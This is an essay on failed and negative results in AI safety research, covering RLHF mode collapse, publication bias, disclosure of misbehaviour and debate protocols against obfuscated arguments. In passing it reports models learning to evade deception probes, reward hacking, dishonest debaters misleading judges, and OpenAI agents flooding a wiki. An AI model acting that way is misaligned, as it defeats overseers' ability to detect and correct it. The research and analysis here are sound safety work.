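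Problems that more effort or money could reduce are similarly hard to classify. Suppose raters always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its benefits and value it at 0 in the other 60%. B has the higher average value, 4 compared with 1, yet raters prefer A in 60% of comparisons. Asking them how strongly they prefer each action would reveal B's higher average value, but takes more effort. Casper and colleagues call this tradeoff between rich and efficient feedback fundamental. But they call the difficulty of evaluating reward models tractable, because developers can carry out "thorough and expensive evaluations".

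Calling a problem "fundamental" to a technique can also suggest, sometimes wrongly, that a better alternative exists. Casper and colleagues call the impossibility of representing a diverse society with one reward function fundamental, but they add that it is a limitation of AI alignment in general, not just RLHF. A developer who abandoned RLHF for that reason might have the same problem with its replacement.

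### What happened to four of the problems

The labels date from 2023, so some of the tractable problems may have become less serious. Mode collapse is a good test because many researchers have worked on it since.

The loss of variety in trained models' answers persists. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that the answers of trained models were very similar across many model families and sizes. It also cites Jain and colleagues for the conclusion that current methods can't selectively preserve variety where it is useful. Selectivity matters because variety is sometimes a fault. As Casper and colleagues point out, an assistant that is 90% sure of an answer should say "probably" every time, not "yes" nine times and "no" once.

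Researchers now have a better idea of the cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse persists even under careful tuning because the usual objective is the average reward. Suppose a user asks for a girl's name, and the reward model gives Ada and Iris a score of 1 each. If the policy answers "Ada" with probability p, its average reward is:

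p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1

The average is the same for every p, so a policy that always answers "Ada" does as well as one that varies. If Ada's score rises to 1.01, always answering "Ada" becomes the best policy.

The usual penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In the standard version, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave both names equally often, "Ada" scores 1.2, the other name scores 1.0, and β is 0.1, the policy will answer "Ada" about 88% of the time. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which is about models collapsing to default answers after training, cites a paper by GX-Chen and colleagues titled *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

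The proposed repairs mostly keep reinforcement learning and change what it rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* changes how training assigns reward to each outcome. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes conditioning the policy on different modes, or kinds of answer. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists other repairs that add a reward for variety, measured by the words in the answers, their likelihood or numerical representations of their meaning. It also distinguishes different wording from different approaches to a mathematical problem, so a model could score better on some of these measures without varying its reasoning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes using annotations.

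This record is consistent with calling mode collapse tractable. The suspected cause is the one Casper and colleagues suggested, and the proposed repairs are the kind they expected. But none of these papers shows that the problem is solved for the models people use, and researchers were still reporting it in October 2026.

Casper and colleagues also classified attackers' ability to exploit trained policies as a tractable problem, but they called this classification marginal because nobody had managed to guarantee robustness against realistic attacks. The evidence since then is mixed. Hu and colleagues developed adversarial training that stopped many more attacks than earlier versions, but far from all of them, and Rando and colleagues see little improvement in worst-case behaviour. The label was right if "tractable" means that developers can reduce the problem, but it looks doubtful if it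 means that they can eliminate it.

There is less recent evidence on reward hacking, which Casper and colleagues called fundamental. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the exploitation of a reward model's blind spots as a well-documented limitation, but it cites papers from 2022 to 2024, including the one by Casper and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their label. Chris Cundy's results on models trained against deception probes are more informative. A probe is an imperfect measure of honesty, and in most settings the models learned to exploit that imperfection to avoid detection.

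Advanced work also remains hard to judge, which is why Samira Nedungadi's group has begun testing models on unpublished biology experiments. The experimental results determine which answer is right, so the tests rely on something other than human judgement. Casper and colleagues said this kind of change would be necessary, although here it applies to testing rather than training.

None of the four labels has clearly turned out wrong, but all of them would be hard to disprove. An unsolved problem may still be tractable, because a repair could arrive next year, and a fundamental problem can become much smaller and still be fundamental. A more useful label would include a prediction, for example that by 2028 some form of RLHF will keep 90% of the original model's variety without making its answers worse.

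### The cost of getting it wrong

If researchers call a repairable fault fundamental, they may abandon a technique that would have worked. In 1994, someone could have concluded from the vanishing gradient problem that recurrent networks would never learn from long sequences. Three years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, a recurrent network that could learn from them. Its design was substantially different, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it repaired the old approach or replaced it.

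The opposite mistake prolongs work that can't succeed. In AI safety it may also encourage a company to release a system on the assumption that a repair is coming. Organisations can find it hard to stop ineffective work. *It's good to feel like you're doing something* reports that staff in American state health departments, interviewed about why ineffective programmes continue, mentioned features of the programmes themselves, limited capacity, funding and relationships with partner organisations. RLHF is similarly built into how companies train language models, so they have reasons to keep repairing it that are unrelated to whether the repairs will work.

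The better choice depends on the cost of another attempt as well as its chance of success. In the Bayes example, a careful second attempt would have about a 23% chance of revealing a sound idea if the first was badly executed, and about a 7% chance if the first was well executed. If the second attempt costs $100,000, it is worth making after a badly executed failure if a sound technique would be worth more than about $430,000, and after a well-executed failure if it would be worth more than about $1.5 million. A funder might sensibly pay for either attempt, particularly if few other ideas address the same danger.

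### Evidence that separates the causes

Google DeepMind's team said it was extremely hard to tell fixable faults from fundamental ones in sparse autoencoders. Several kinds of evidence can help, though each can mislead.

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained without the penalty for moving away from the original model often learned to produce nonsense that scored well. This shows that the reward model had faults and that the penalty limited how far the language models exploited them. Ablations could also test Redwood's explanations for its classifier's failure, such as a small model and too many borderline examples. If a larger model with clearer examples failed in the same way, those explanations would be less plausible.

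Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure by replacing one component with a perfect version. In a simple game where they know the true reward, they can train one policy on that reward and another on the learned reward model. If only the second policy misbehaves, the reward model is probably at fault. If both do, better human feedback won't be enough. This is much harder with a chatbot, because nobody has the true reward. Developers usually judge the reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results. Casper and colleagues warn that this test may miss the same errors as the training, since both rely on human approval.

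Comparing stages of training can show that a problem has more than one cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, raises the model's chance of solving a reasoning problem in a single attempt but lowers its chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time before training, and afterwards always solves one and never the other. Its average success rate rises from 30% to 50%, but given ten attempts at each problem, it used to have a 97% chance of solving each one and can now solve only one of them. Another study found that the standard format for chatbot conversations also reduces variety. Changing the reinforcement learning stage may therefore leave part of the loss of variety in place.

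Varied implementations help to rule out poor execution. A bug or a bad setting might explain repetitive answers from one laboratory's models, but it is much less likely to explain them when models from many developers do the same. The implementations have to differ in the part under suspicion, and several studies of sparse autoencoders did not meet this condition because they used the same collection of autoencoders. Different developers who train on similar human preferences could likewise share a fault.

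Scaling trends show whether a fault shrinks as models or datasets grow. If the failure rate falls from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1% as a model doubles in size three times, nothing yet suggests a limit. If it falls from 8% to 6%, 5% and 4.5%, each improvement is half the previous one, and the rate will level off at 4% if the pattern continues. That suggests a fault that size alone won't remove, although a different training method might. Sometimes a fault gets worse with scale. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a finding that larger models are often less varied than smaller ones, and Casper and colleagues cite one that more capable agents are more likely to hack their rewards. A developer who expects scale to fix either problem needs a reason to think the trend will reverse.

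Proofs provide the best grounds for calling a problem fundamental, because they cover implementations that nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that reward hacking should be expected by default under mild conditions, and a result by Skalse and colleagues that unhackable measures of reward are very rare in complex environments. These results are good reasons not to wait for a perfect reward model. Developers still need experiments to find out how much harm reward hacking will do in a particular chatbot.

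## Which failures get published

Researchers can argue about why a technique failed only if they hear about the failure. Many failed projects probably leave no public record because the people who ran them never write them up, reviewers reject the papers, or an employer keeps the results private.

Unpublished failures would matter less if successes went unpublished equally often. Suppose researchers publish 90% of the tests in which a technique works and 10% of the tests in which it fails. Ten successes and ten failures would then leave, on average, nine published successes and one published failure, and someone who finds that record will probably think the technique is reliable.

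Nobody appears to have measured publication bias within AI safety research, so the evidence must come from machine learning more broadly and from other sciences. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) cites clinical research in which studies that found no difference between groups were less likely to be published than studies with significant results. Safety research may be less or more biased. To find out, someone would need a list of projects compiled before their results were known. A funder or training programme could record every project it supports and check two years later which had led to a paper or a post.

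### Deciding whether to write it up

Suppose it takes two weeks to write up a failed project. The field gains time on average if the write-up has more than about a 15% chance of saving another team three months of work. But the author doesn't get that time back, so an author who cares about her own career may sensibly move on to the next project.

Karl and colleagues think the usual rewards in machine learning make this worse. Researchers choose projects that are unlikely to fail because they have to publish regularly. Few re-implement and compare existing methods, because a paper proposing a new one is much more likely to be published. Karl and colleagues admit they were frustrated when reviewers rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results.

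A failure can also go unreported because researchers present it as a success. Gencoglu and colleagues describe "HARKing", or hypothesising after the results are known, in which researchers come up with an explanation after seeing their results and present it as the hypothesis they had been testing. In what the field jokingly calls "grad student descent", students keep modifying a model until one version scores slightly better, and someone then comes up with a reason for the improvement. A safety team might build a monitor to catch sabotage, find that it catches only careless programming, and publish a paper on code quality without mentioning that the monitor failed to catch sabotage.

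Even authors with a successful result may leave out their earlier failed attempts, in case these make the work look less impressive. Karl and colleagues would like more authors to include them, and point to an influential 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi that has a section on changes that didn't help. They also suggest that winners of research competitions describe their failed attempts, since these authors already know their papers will be published.

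The publisher Springer Nature asked 11,069 researchers about null results, meaning studies that don't find the expected effect. The survey covered science in general, not AI safety. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* gives the answers of 1,489 people who had obtained null results and thought it important to share such results, but had never tried to. They could choose any number of concerns from a list:

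| Concern about publishing null results in a journal | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept them | 69% |
| I don't know which journals to send them to | 52% |
| I didn't know it was possible | 37% |
| Other researchers are less likely to cite them | 35% |
| There is no incentive to share them | 32% |
| My co-authors or research group would not want to | 25% |
| It takes too much time | 20% |
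| It might damage my career | 13% |
| My institution or funder doesn't allow it | 9% |

Only 4% doubted that sharing null results was very useful, which is unsurprising because the group included only people who had already said it was important. The more useful finding is that many of them expected rejection without having tried to publish any.

### What happens in review

Those fears may be somewhat exaggerated. Of 2,119 respondents who had submitted a paper based mostly or entirely on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their most recent one, 37% said it had ended in rejection, and the rest couldn't remember.

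However, people probably submit their most convincing null results, and the 58% includes papers that several journals had already rejected. An American physicist said three journals rejected a null result before a fourth accepted it, while the group's positive results typically needed one submission. The group's first-choice journal would have reached more of the right readers, and colleagues still describe the idea that the result disproved as "plausible but untested". A Danish medical researcher tried about a dozen journals over two years, and had to make the paper sound less negative before one accepted it.

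The survey has no acceptance rate for positive results, so it can't show how much harder null results are to publish. It is also hard to divide the blame between authors and journals. Gencoglu and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that authors' reluctance is the main cause of publication bias, but add that authors may just be responding to editors' preferences. If a researcher expects a rejection and never submits, the journal's records will show no sign of bias.

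Some kinds of failure are probably easier to publish than others. Karl and colleagues say that negative results about existing methods have a better reputation than those about new methods and are published more often. They support this with well-known examples, such as the vanishing gradient problem, rather than a count. The claim is still plausible, because a fault in a popular method affects everyone who uses it, whereas few people need to know that an unknown method didn't work. In AI safety, the backdoor experiment and the attacks on obfuscated gradients both concerned methods that other people had proposed. A leading conference also accepted Redwood's paper on its own injury classifier, but the team published its frankest account of what had gone wrong separately.

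Researchers can still lose funding for publishing evidence that an existing method fails. One physics professor told Springer Nature about losing a grant over a paper that showed a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases, even though other researchers often cite the paper.

Karl and colleagues also answer several objections to publishing more failures. One is that a failure is not very informative, since the method might have worked with better settings, on a different problem or without a programming error. They reply that a small improvement can also come from lucky settings or carefully chosen datasets, and that reviewers should insist on good experiments in both cases.

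This is only partly convincing. A single working version is enough to show that a technique can work, whereas a failure like Redwood's may be specific to the version tested. Karl and colleagues seem to recognise this difference in their advice to reviewers, which sets extra conditions for new methods that fail. The failure should not have been obvious in advance, and the authors should explain it, or at least suggest research that might. They also consider open, usable code even more important for a negative result than for a positive one.

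Another objection is that publishing more negative results would lower average quality. Karl and colleagues accept that a typical paper with an improvement is likely to have more impact than one without, and they don't want most conference papers to report negative results. But they compare a reviewer who judges papers by performance alone to a model that relies on one noisy feature and ignores the rest.

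Karl and colleagues are less persuasive about whether publishing negative results would create new biases. Reviewers might favour failures that fit a popular opinion, and authors might choose fashionable topics for their negative results. Karl and colleagues answer that positive results have the same problem and that publishing negative ones won't make it worse. But it could in AI safety, where people disagree about whole research programmes. If sceptics of interpretability are the most eager to read about its failures, journals could publish many more negative results and still give a poor picture of which techniques fail most.

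### Workshops, journals and forum posts

A researcher can now submit a failed safety project to several venues, most of which want an explanation of the failure as well as the result. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, lets authors label a main-track paper "Negative Results" if its main contribution is understanding a negative result. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* also describes an experimental track for studies that check earlier work, which suits papers showing that an existing method fails.

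The workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) has specialised in disappointing results for longer. Its 2026 meeting, at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in April, invited work on the limitations of large language models, including failures of safety training and of robustness to attack. The organisers asked for four things in each full paper:

- a precisely stated problem, with the improvement the authors were hoping for;
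- a solution from earlier research, and the conditions under which it should work;
- the outcome, including how far it fell short, with error bars and the computing budget;
- an investigation of why it failed.

The last of these is hard to do in four pages. Even Google DeepMind's team couldn't do it for sparse autoencoders, and most authors have fewer resources. But ICBINB also accepted two-page papers that only had to describe a challenge and a negative outcome, so researchers could report failures they couldn't explain.

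The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) is due to meet in Budapest in late October 2026. It accepts a wide range of evidence, including simple baselines that do suspiciously well, proofs that a technique shouldn't be expected to work, and systems that break a rule they were trained to follow. This year the organisers are inviting contributors whose papers are accepted to nominate the original positive study, so that both sides can discuss the failure. That could help separate faulty techniques from faulty tests, because the technique's designers may notice at once that the test used the wrong settings.

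These workshops are small. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, lists 118 papers from the first six meetings of the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, held between 2020 and 2025. By comparison, Karl and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers were publishing over 4,000 AI papers a month in 2023.

Safety research may soon have its own journal. In September 2026 the Alignment Journal was accepting papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors say negative results are in scope and they "would like more of them". They mention impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the authors can say why the attempt failed.

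Many failures in safety research are of other kinds. The journal favours claims that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It normally declines, without review, attack and defence results that don't engage with theory, as well as training techniques that lack a principled basis and are judged mainly by performance. An engineer who finds that a new kind of refusal training doesn't reduce harmful answers would probably have to connect this to a more general claim. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey contains many results that would suit the journal better. Despite its preference for theory, the journal also welcomes rigorous experiments on misaligned behaviour in leading models.

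Forum posts have no such requirements and can appear within a day. DeepMind's team published its sparse autoencoder results this way. But scrutiny of these posts is uneven. The Alignment Journal said in plans published in April 2026 that a few pieces of informal research attract close attention but most get no deep expert review. A newcomer who posts a careful null result may get no comments, let alone the informed criticism that a well-known team can expect of its failures.

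Even informal, personal lists of failures can leave some out. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* covers a sabbatical that its author spent trying out different areas. It describes the projects that "still have something to say" and omits write-ups of others that "failed fast".

### Registering experiments in advance

Aaron Scher proposed a public registry in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans to it before running an experiment. An associated journal would accept negative and neutral results, ideally with a promise to publish whatever the researchers found. Anyone could then see what others had tried and which registered experiments had no published results.

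Scher hoped this would prevent duplicated work. He also thought that automated researchers might one day read thousands of small studies, more than any person has time to read, and use them to forecast how an AI system will behave. Even a minor null result could be useful for those forecasts.

He then listed reasons why the registry might not work. It would need reviewers to keep out badly executed projects, and the best reviewers might have more valuable work to do. Writing up a failure takes time, especially for a journal that colleagues don't respect. The registry would miss private research. It would also need support from most of the field, and each person has little reason to join before the others do. He wasn't sure whether it would make research more varied, by steering people away from the same bad idea, or less varied, by drawing everyone's attention to others' work.

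Scher's hardest problem was how to handle research that could be dangerous to publish. More people would find such work if the registry included it, but if the registry omitted it, a newcomer might notice a gap among the projects and work out what belonged there. Scher noticed that this argument "proves too much", because it would count against any clear overview of the field. Preregistration adds a more specific problem, because a researcher who has promised to publish may discover something harmful, and people could then infer from her sudden silence that she had found something.

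Scher concluded that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given its costs and chances of success. He preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from respected researchers. A grant would compensate the author for the two lost weeks, but it wouldn't reduce selective reporting by people who don't apply for one.

Other proposals change how journals review papers. Gencoglu and colleagues suggest a format that psychologists call a registered report, in which authors submit a hypothesis and an experimental design. Reviewers suggest improvements and decide whether to accept the paper. The authors run the experiment only after acceptance, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result.

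Karl and colleagues suggest a two-stage review that interferes less with a fast-moving field. Researchers run their experiments first, but submit a short version of the paper with the results removed. Reviewers make an initial decision based on the idea and the design, then see the results and check the complete paper.

Under two-stage review, researchers already know that their technique has failed, so they may never submit the paper. Reviewers can also reject a paper at the second stage, perhaps for design faults that they would have overlooked if the technique had worked. A registered report avoids both problems, and reviewers can catch design faults like Redwood's before anyone spends money on the experiment.

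But registered reports are slow, and much safety research is exploratory. Someone investigating why a model behaves strangely may change her question every day. The method makes more sense for expensive tests of a specific claim, such as whether a particular kind of training removes backdoors. Gencoglu and colleagues admit there are too few good reviewers to use registered reports for every paper. The Alignment Journal hopes to attract reviewers by paying most of them between $500 and $2,000 per paper, although it calls the payments an experiment and may end them.

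A single journal can't easily require preregistration, because authors who dislike it can publish elsewhere. According to Karl and colleagues, preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because researchers need to be able to change their plans quickly.

### Commercial secrecy and dangerous findings

Better journals won't help researchers whose employers forbid publication. Companies run much of the research on leading models, and a company that reveals a failed approach may save its competitors months of work. Karl and colleagues describe a game-theoretic study by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which publishing negative results can be best for both society and the competing researchers, but only if competition is not too fierce. A winner-take-all race, such as one to file a patent, doesn't meet that condition. Competition between AI companies has some features of such a race,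 so one might expect them to keep many failures to themselves, though this is inferred from a game-theoretic model rather than measured.

Publishing a failure may embarrass a company as well as help its rivals. In September 2026 outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month the company published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, and rules for disclosing such cases. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. The company had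 often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or include them in the documents for a new model.

Under the new rules, OpenAI intends to publish cases sooner, even if it hasn't explained or fixed the behaviour. The cases are reports about models, not tests of particular techniques, but they can show that a safeguard didn't work. OpenAI still decides which cases meet its criteria, and it has asked for industry-wide standards.

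Some researchers don't publish failed techniques because they worry about making AI more capable. Suppose a team trains an agent to review its plans, hoping to make it more cautious. The agent becomes no more cautious, but it completes far more tasks. If the team published a paper, other safety researchers would learn that the idea had failed, but every developer could also learn how to build a more powerful agent. The team might reasonably decide that the warning isn't worth the risk, particularly if few people were likely to repeat the experiment.

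Some findings would help attackers, but the danger may be temporary. If a tester discovers that a chatbot's filter misses requests written in a certain way, publishing an example lets anyone misuse the chatbot until the company fixes the filter. The tester can tell the company first and publish later. She can also describe the type of weakness and how often the attack succeeded without giving the exact wording, but then other researchers can't repeat the attack to check the company's fix.

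### Are alarming findings over-reported?

Some people accuse safety researchers of the opposite bias, saying they pick out the most frightening examples of bad behaviour by AI models, much as companies may pick out their most impressive successes. Both biases could exist at once, because breaking a safeguard counts as a success for the person testing it.

Suppose twenty teams attack the same safeguard and only one gets through. If the other nineteen publish nothing, readers will see only the paper about the successful attack and will greatly underestimate how much protection the safeguard offers.

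Techniques look better than they are when designers don't publish their failures, and worse when testers don't publish their failed attempts to find flaws. These errors depend on different people's incentives, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, and nobody can say which is larger without measuring them.

Researchers can make their alarming results easier to judge by reporting how much testing it took to find them. OpenAI warned that its six reports describe individual instances and don't indicate how often its models misbehave. A tester who publishes three transcripts of a model lying has shown that it can lie. If she adds that she ran 1,000 scenarios and explains how she chose them, readers can also estimate how often it lies in scenarios of that kind.

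## How recorded failures are reused, and when they go out of date

A published failure can save other researchers from repeating an experiment. Occasionally it also leads them to a better method, as happened with debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

The judge may be unable to check a whole piece of work, so the debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can check. Suppose one AI has written a large program, and a second AI claims that one of the program's functions gives a wrong answer. The first AI defends the function by citing the manual for a library it uses, and the second replies that the company has a different version installed. The judge then only has to check which version is installed. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that a judge could in principle settle extremely complex questions this way, but their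 proof assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* what happened when people took the parts of debaters and judges and argued about physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them:

| What went wrong | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| A debater avoided giving precise answers | Both sides state their claims in a fixed format, and the debate continues on one of them |
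| Each claim was correct, but together they were misleading | Debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
| A debater made an ambiguous statement and chose its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from the time of the statement |
| A debater kept returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs part of a debater's score |

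They had no fix for another problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 100 necessary steps, one of which is false. The honest debater can challenge only one step and has to guess which, so they find the flaw 1% of the time. In 100 separate debates with random challenges, they would find it at least once about 63% of the time. Checking every step would certainly find it, but would make the debate unnecessary.

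Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can construct such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks claims that would probably be true if the answer were right, have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, and are substantial enough to support the answer. If the debater makes ten such claims in defence of a wrong answer, about five will be false, and false assumptions can support almost any conclusion.

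Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but working out which would be a step towards factoring it. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they saw no obvious difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

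This resemblance also harms honest debaters. Even if all 100 steps are true, a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a hard-to-find mistake somewhere. A judge who checks one random step will find it correct every time in the honest argument and 99% of the time in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose it when it was wrong. An argument could meet this condition by being short enough to check or by being robust, meaning that its conclusion would be wrong only if many of its steps were. Identifying these properties made the failure much easier to reuse, because robustness later became the main assumption of a new method.

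### Prover-estimator debate

One earlier solution required a debater to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge, which lost most of the efficiency that made debate attractive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the process of narrowing the disagreement but changes what the opponent has to do.

1. The prover makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims.
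2. The estimator says how likely each combination of true and false claims is, which also gives a probability for each claim.
3. The prover chooses one of the claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points by correctly saying which way the estimator is wrong, and loses points by getting the direction wrong. In the last round, the prover's score is:

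score = a × (h − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability and h is the person's judgement, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover sets a to 1 to mark p as too low, −1 to mark it as too high, and 0 to mark it as about right. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the answer implied by its probabilities for the smaller claims.

In the 100-step argument, the estimator can now say that the conclusion is false and that each step has a 99% chance of being true. These statements are consistent if exactly one step is false. If the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 points when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average, it gains nothing:

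0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The estimator has avoided losing points without having to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average gains while using only moderately more computing power.

The word "moderately" is accurate only if each claim is divided into a few parts. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the 100-way division helps explain the method but is impractical to run.

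An honest prover must also be able to answer every question its argument raises, and the argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing each smaller claim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. When ρ is low, small errors in those claims have little effect on the conclusion.

For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and someone claims that most studies support it. At least 50 of the 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100 because a single error can overturn it.

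Without stability, a dishonest estimator could give the same 99% probabilities for a true argument. The honest prover would gain only 0.01 points by correcting one, which might not make up for the points it had already lost. The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since a dishonest prover still can't expect to profit. But a company that needs an answer may not be able to wait for a stable argument, and nobody knows how many important questions have one.

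The theorem has also changed, because an early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main result wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version explains the change. Someone who relies on a saved copy of the first version may therefore be using an outdated theorem.

### A better protocol and a failed test

Four of the authors then produced a simpler protocol. In the version that Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the opponent first checks whether the argument is too fragile, in which case the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the prover is lying, the chance of catching it after d rounds is at least:

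1 / ρᵈ

In the drug example, an opponent who picks one of the 200 favourable studies has at least a 25% chance of picking a bad one. Ten independent picks would find one about 94% of the time. If the claim had instead depended on 50 of 99 studies, one bad study would be enough to overturn it, and a random pick would find that study only 2% of the time.

The new protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. Its guarantee against lying holds for every question, rather than only on average over many questions as before. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side, whatever the other side does.

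Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only use human judgement by asking people questions. A checker would have to ask about at least 90 steps of a 100-step argument to be right at least 95% of the time, if every step is necessary. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't avoid the problem. It takes seven halvings to get from 128 steps to one, and choosing a half at random each time leads to the flawed step with a probability of 1/2⁷, or 1 in 128.

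These results narrow the failure that Barnes and Christiano reported. Debate can work for long arguments if they are stable, but for fragile ones, the unsolved problem is now a proven limit. Li and colleagues say that a better protocol might use more information about how human judgement works or take advantage of the prover's computational limits, so debate may be worth retrying on fragile arguments if such a protocol is developed.

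Making the method work with real models is a separate problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used questions about long reading passages and started with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and breaking questions down in ways that led to correct answers.

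Neither model clearly learned its task. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the main claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had been given the passage. Training an 8-billion-parameter version for four days didn't help much.

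Guan and Hou rightly say that this doesn't refute the theory, because the argument can't be stable if its parts have little to do with the whole, and the experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and describe the failures as structural rather than a result of small scale. But they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and their experiments can't separate these explanations. The failure was inconclusive, and it isn't evidence that prover-estimator debate can't prevent obfuscation, because the experiment didn't test that.

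### Turning a failed experiment into a test

Researchers can also reuse the set-up of a failed experiment. SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes one based on Farrell and colleagues' attempt at unlearning, which had performed worse than existing methods. The test measures how much a model's accuracy falls on dangerous biology questions while its accuracy on unrelated exam questions stays nearly the same.

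The failure made this a useful test because the existing autoencoders left plenty of room for improvement. But a test that compares autoencoders only with one another can hide the original result. A new autoencoder may remove twice as much dangerous knowledge as an old one and still remove less than an ordinary unlearning method. A benchmark built from a failed experiment should keep the baseline that the technique failed to beat.

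### When old failures stop applying

Language models change quickly, and people may keep citing a failure after newer models have overcome it. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman criticised researchers who used failures of older language systems as evidence about current ones. One of his examples was a 2017 finding that adding a distracting sentence to a passage made reading-comprehension systems give wrong answers. Researchers kept citing it as a general weakness of the technology after much better systems had appeared. Bowman worried that such claims would damage researchers' credibility and leave people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

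Debate experiments show how much a verdict can depend on the model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, had one AI propose an answer and another decide whether to agree with it. A weaker AI then judged the answer. Their baseline was "consultancy", in which the judge hears only from the AI that proposed the answer. They scored judges on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. These are some of their results:

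| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 |

Debate helped in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks. A researcher who tested only the smallest pair on code would have recorded a negative result that didn't hold for the larger pair. Elasky and colleagues think the weakest judges failed because they summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made simple arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

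Their positive result also has limits. The critic could agree with the proposer, so, as one reader objected, this was not the contest between opponents that the theory describes. The researchers didn't train the debaters, and training might teach them to exploit the judge. The judges also relied heavily on the critic. On one measure, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong.

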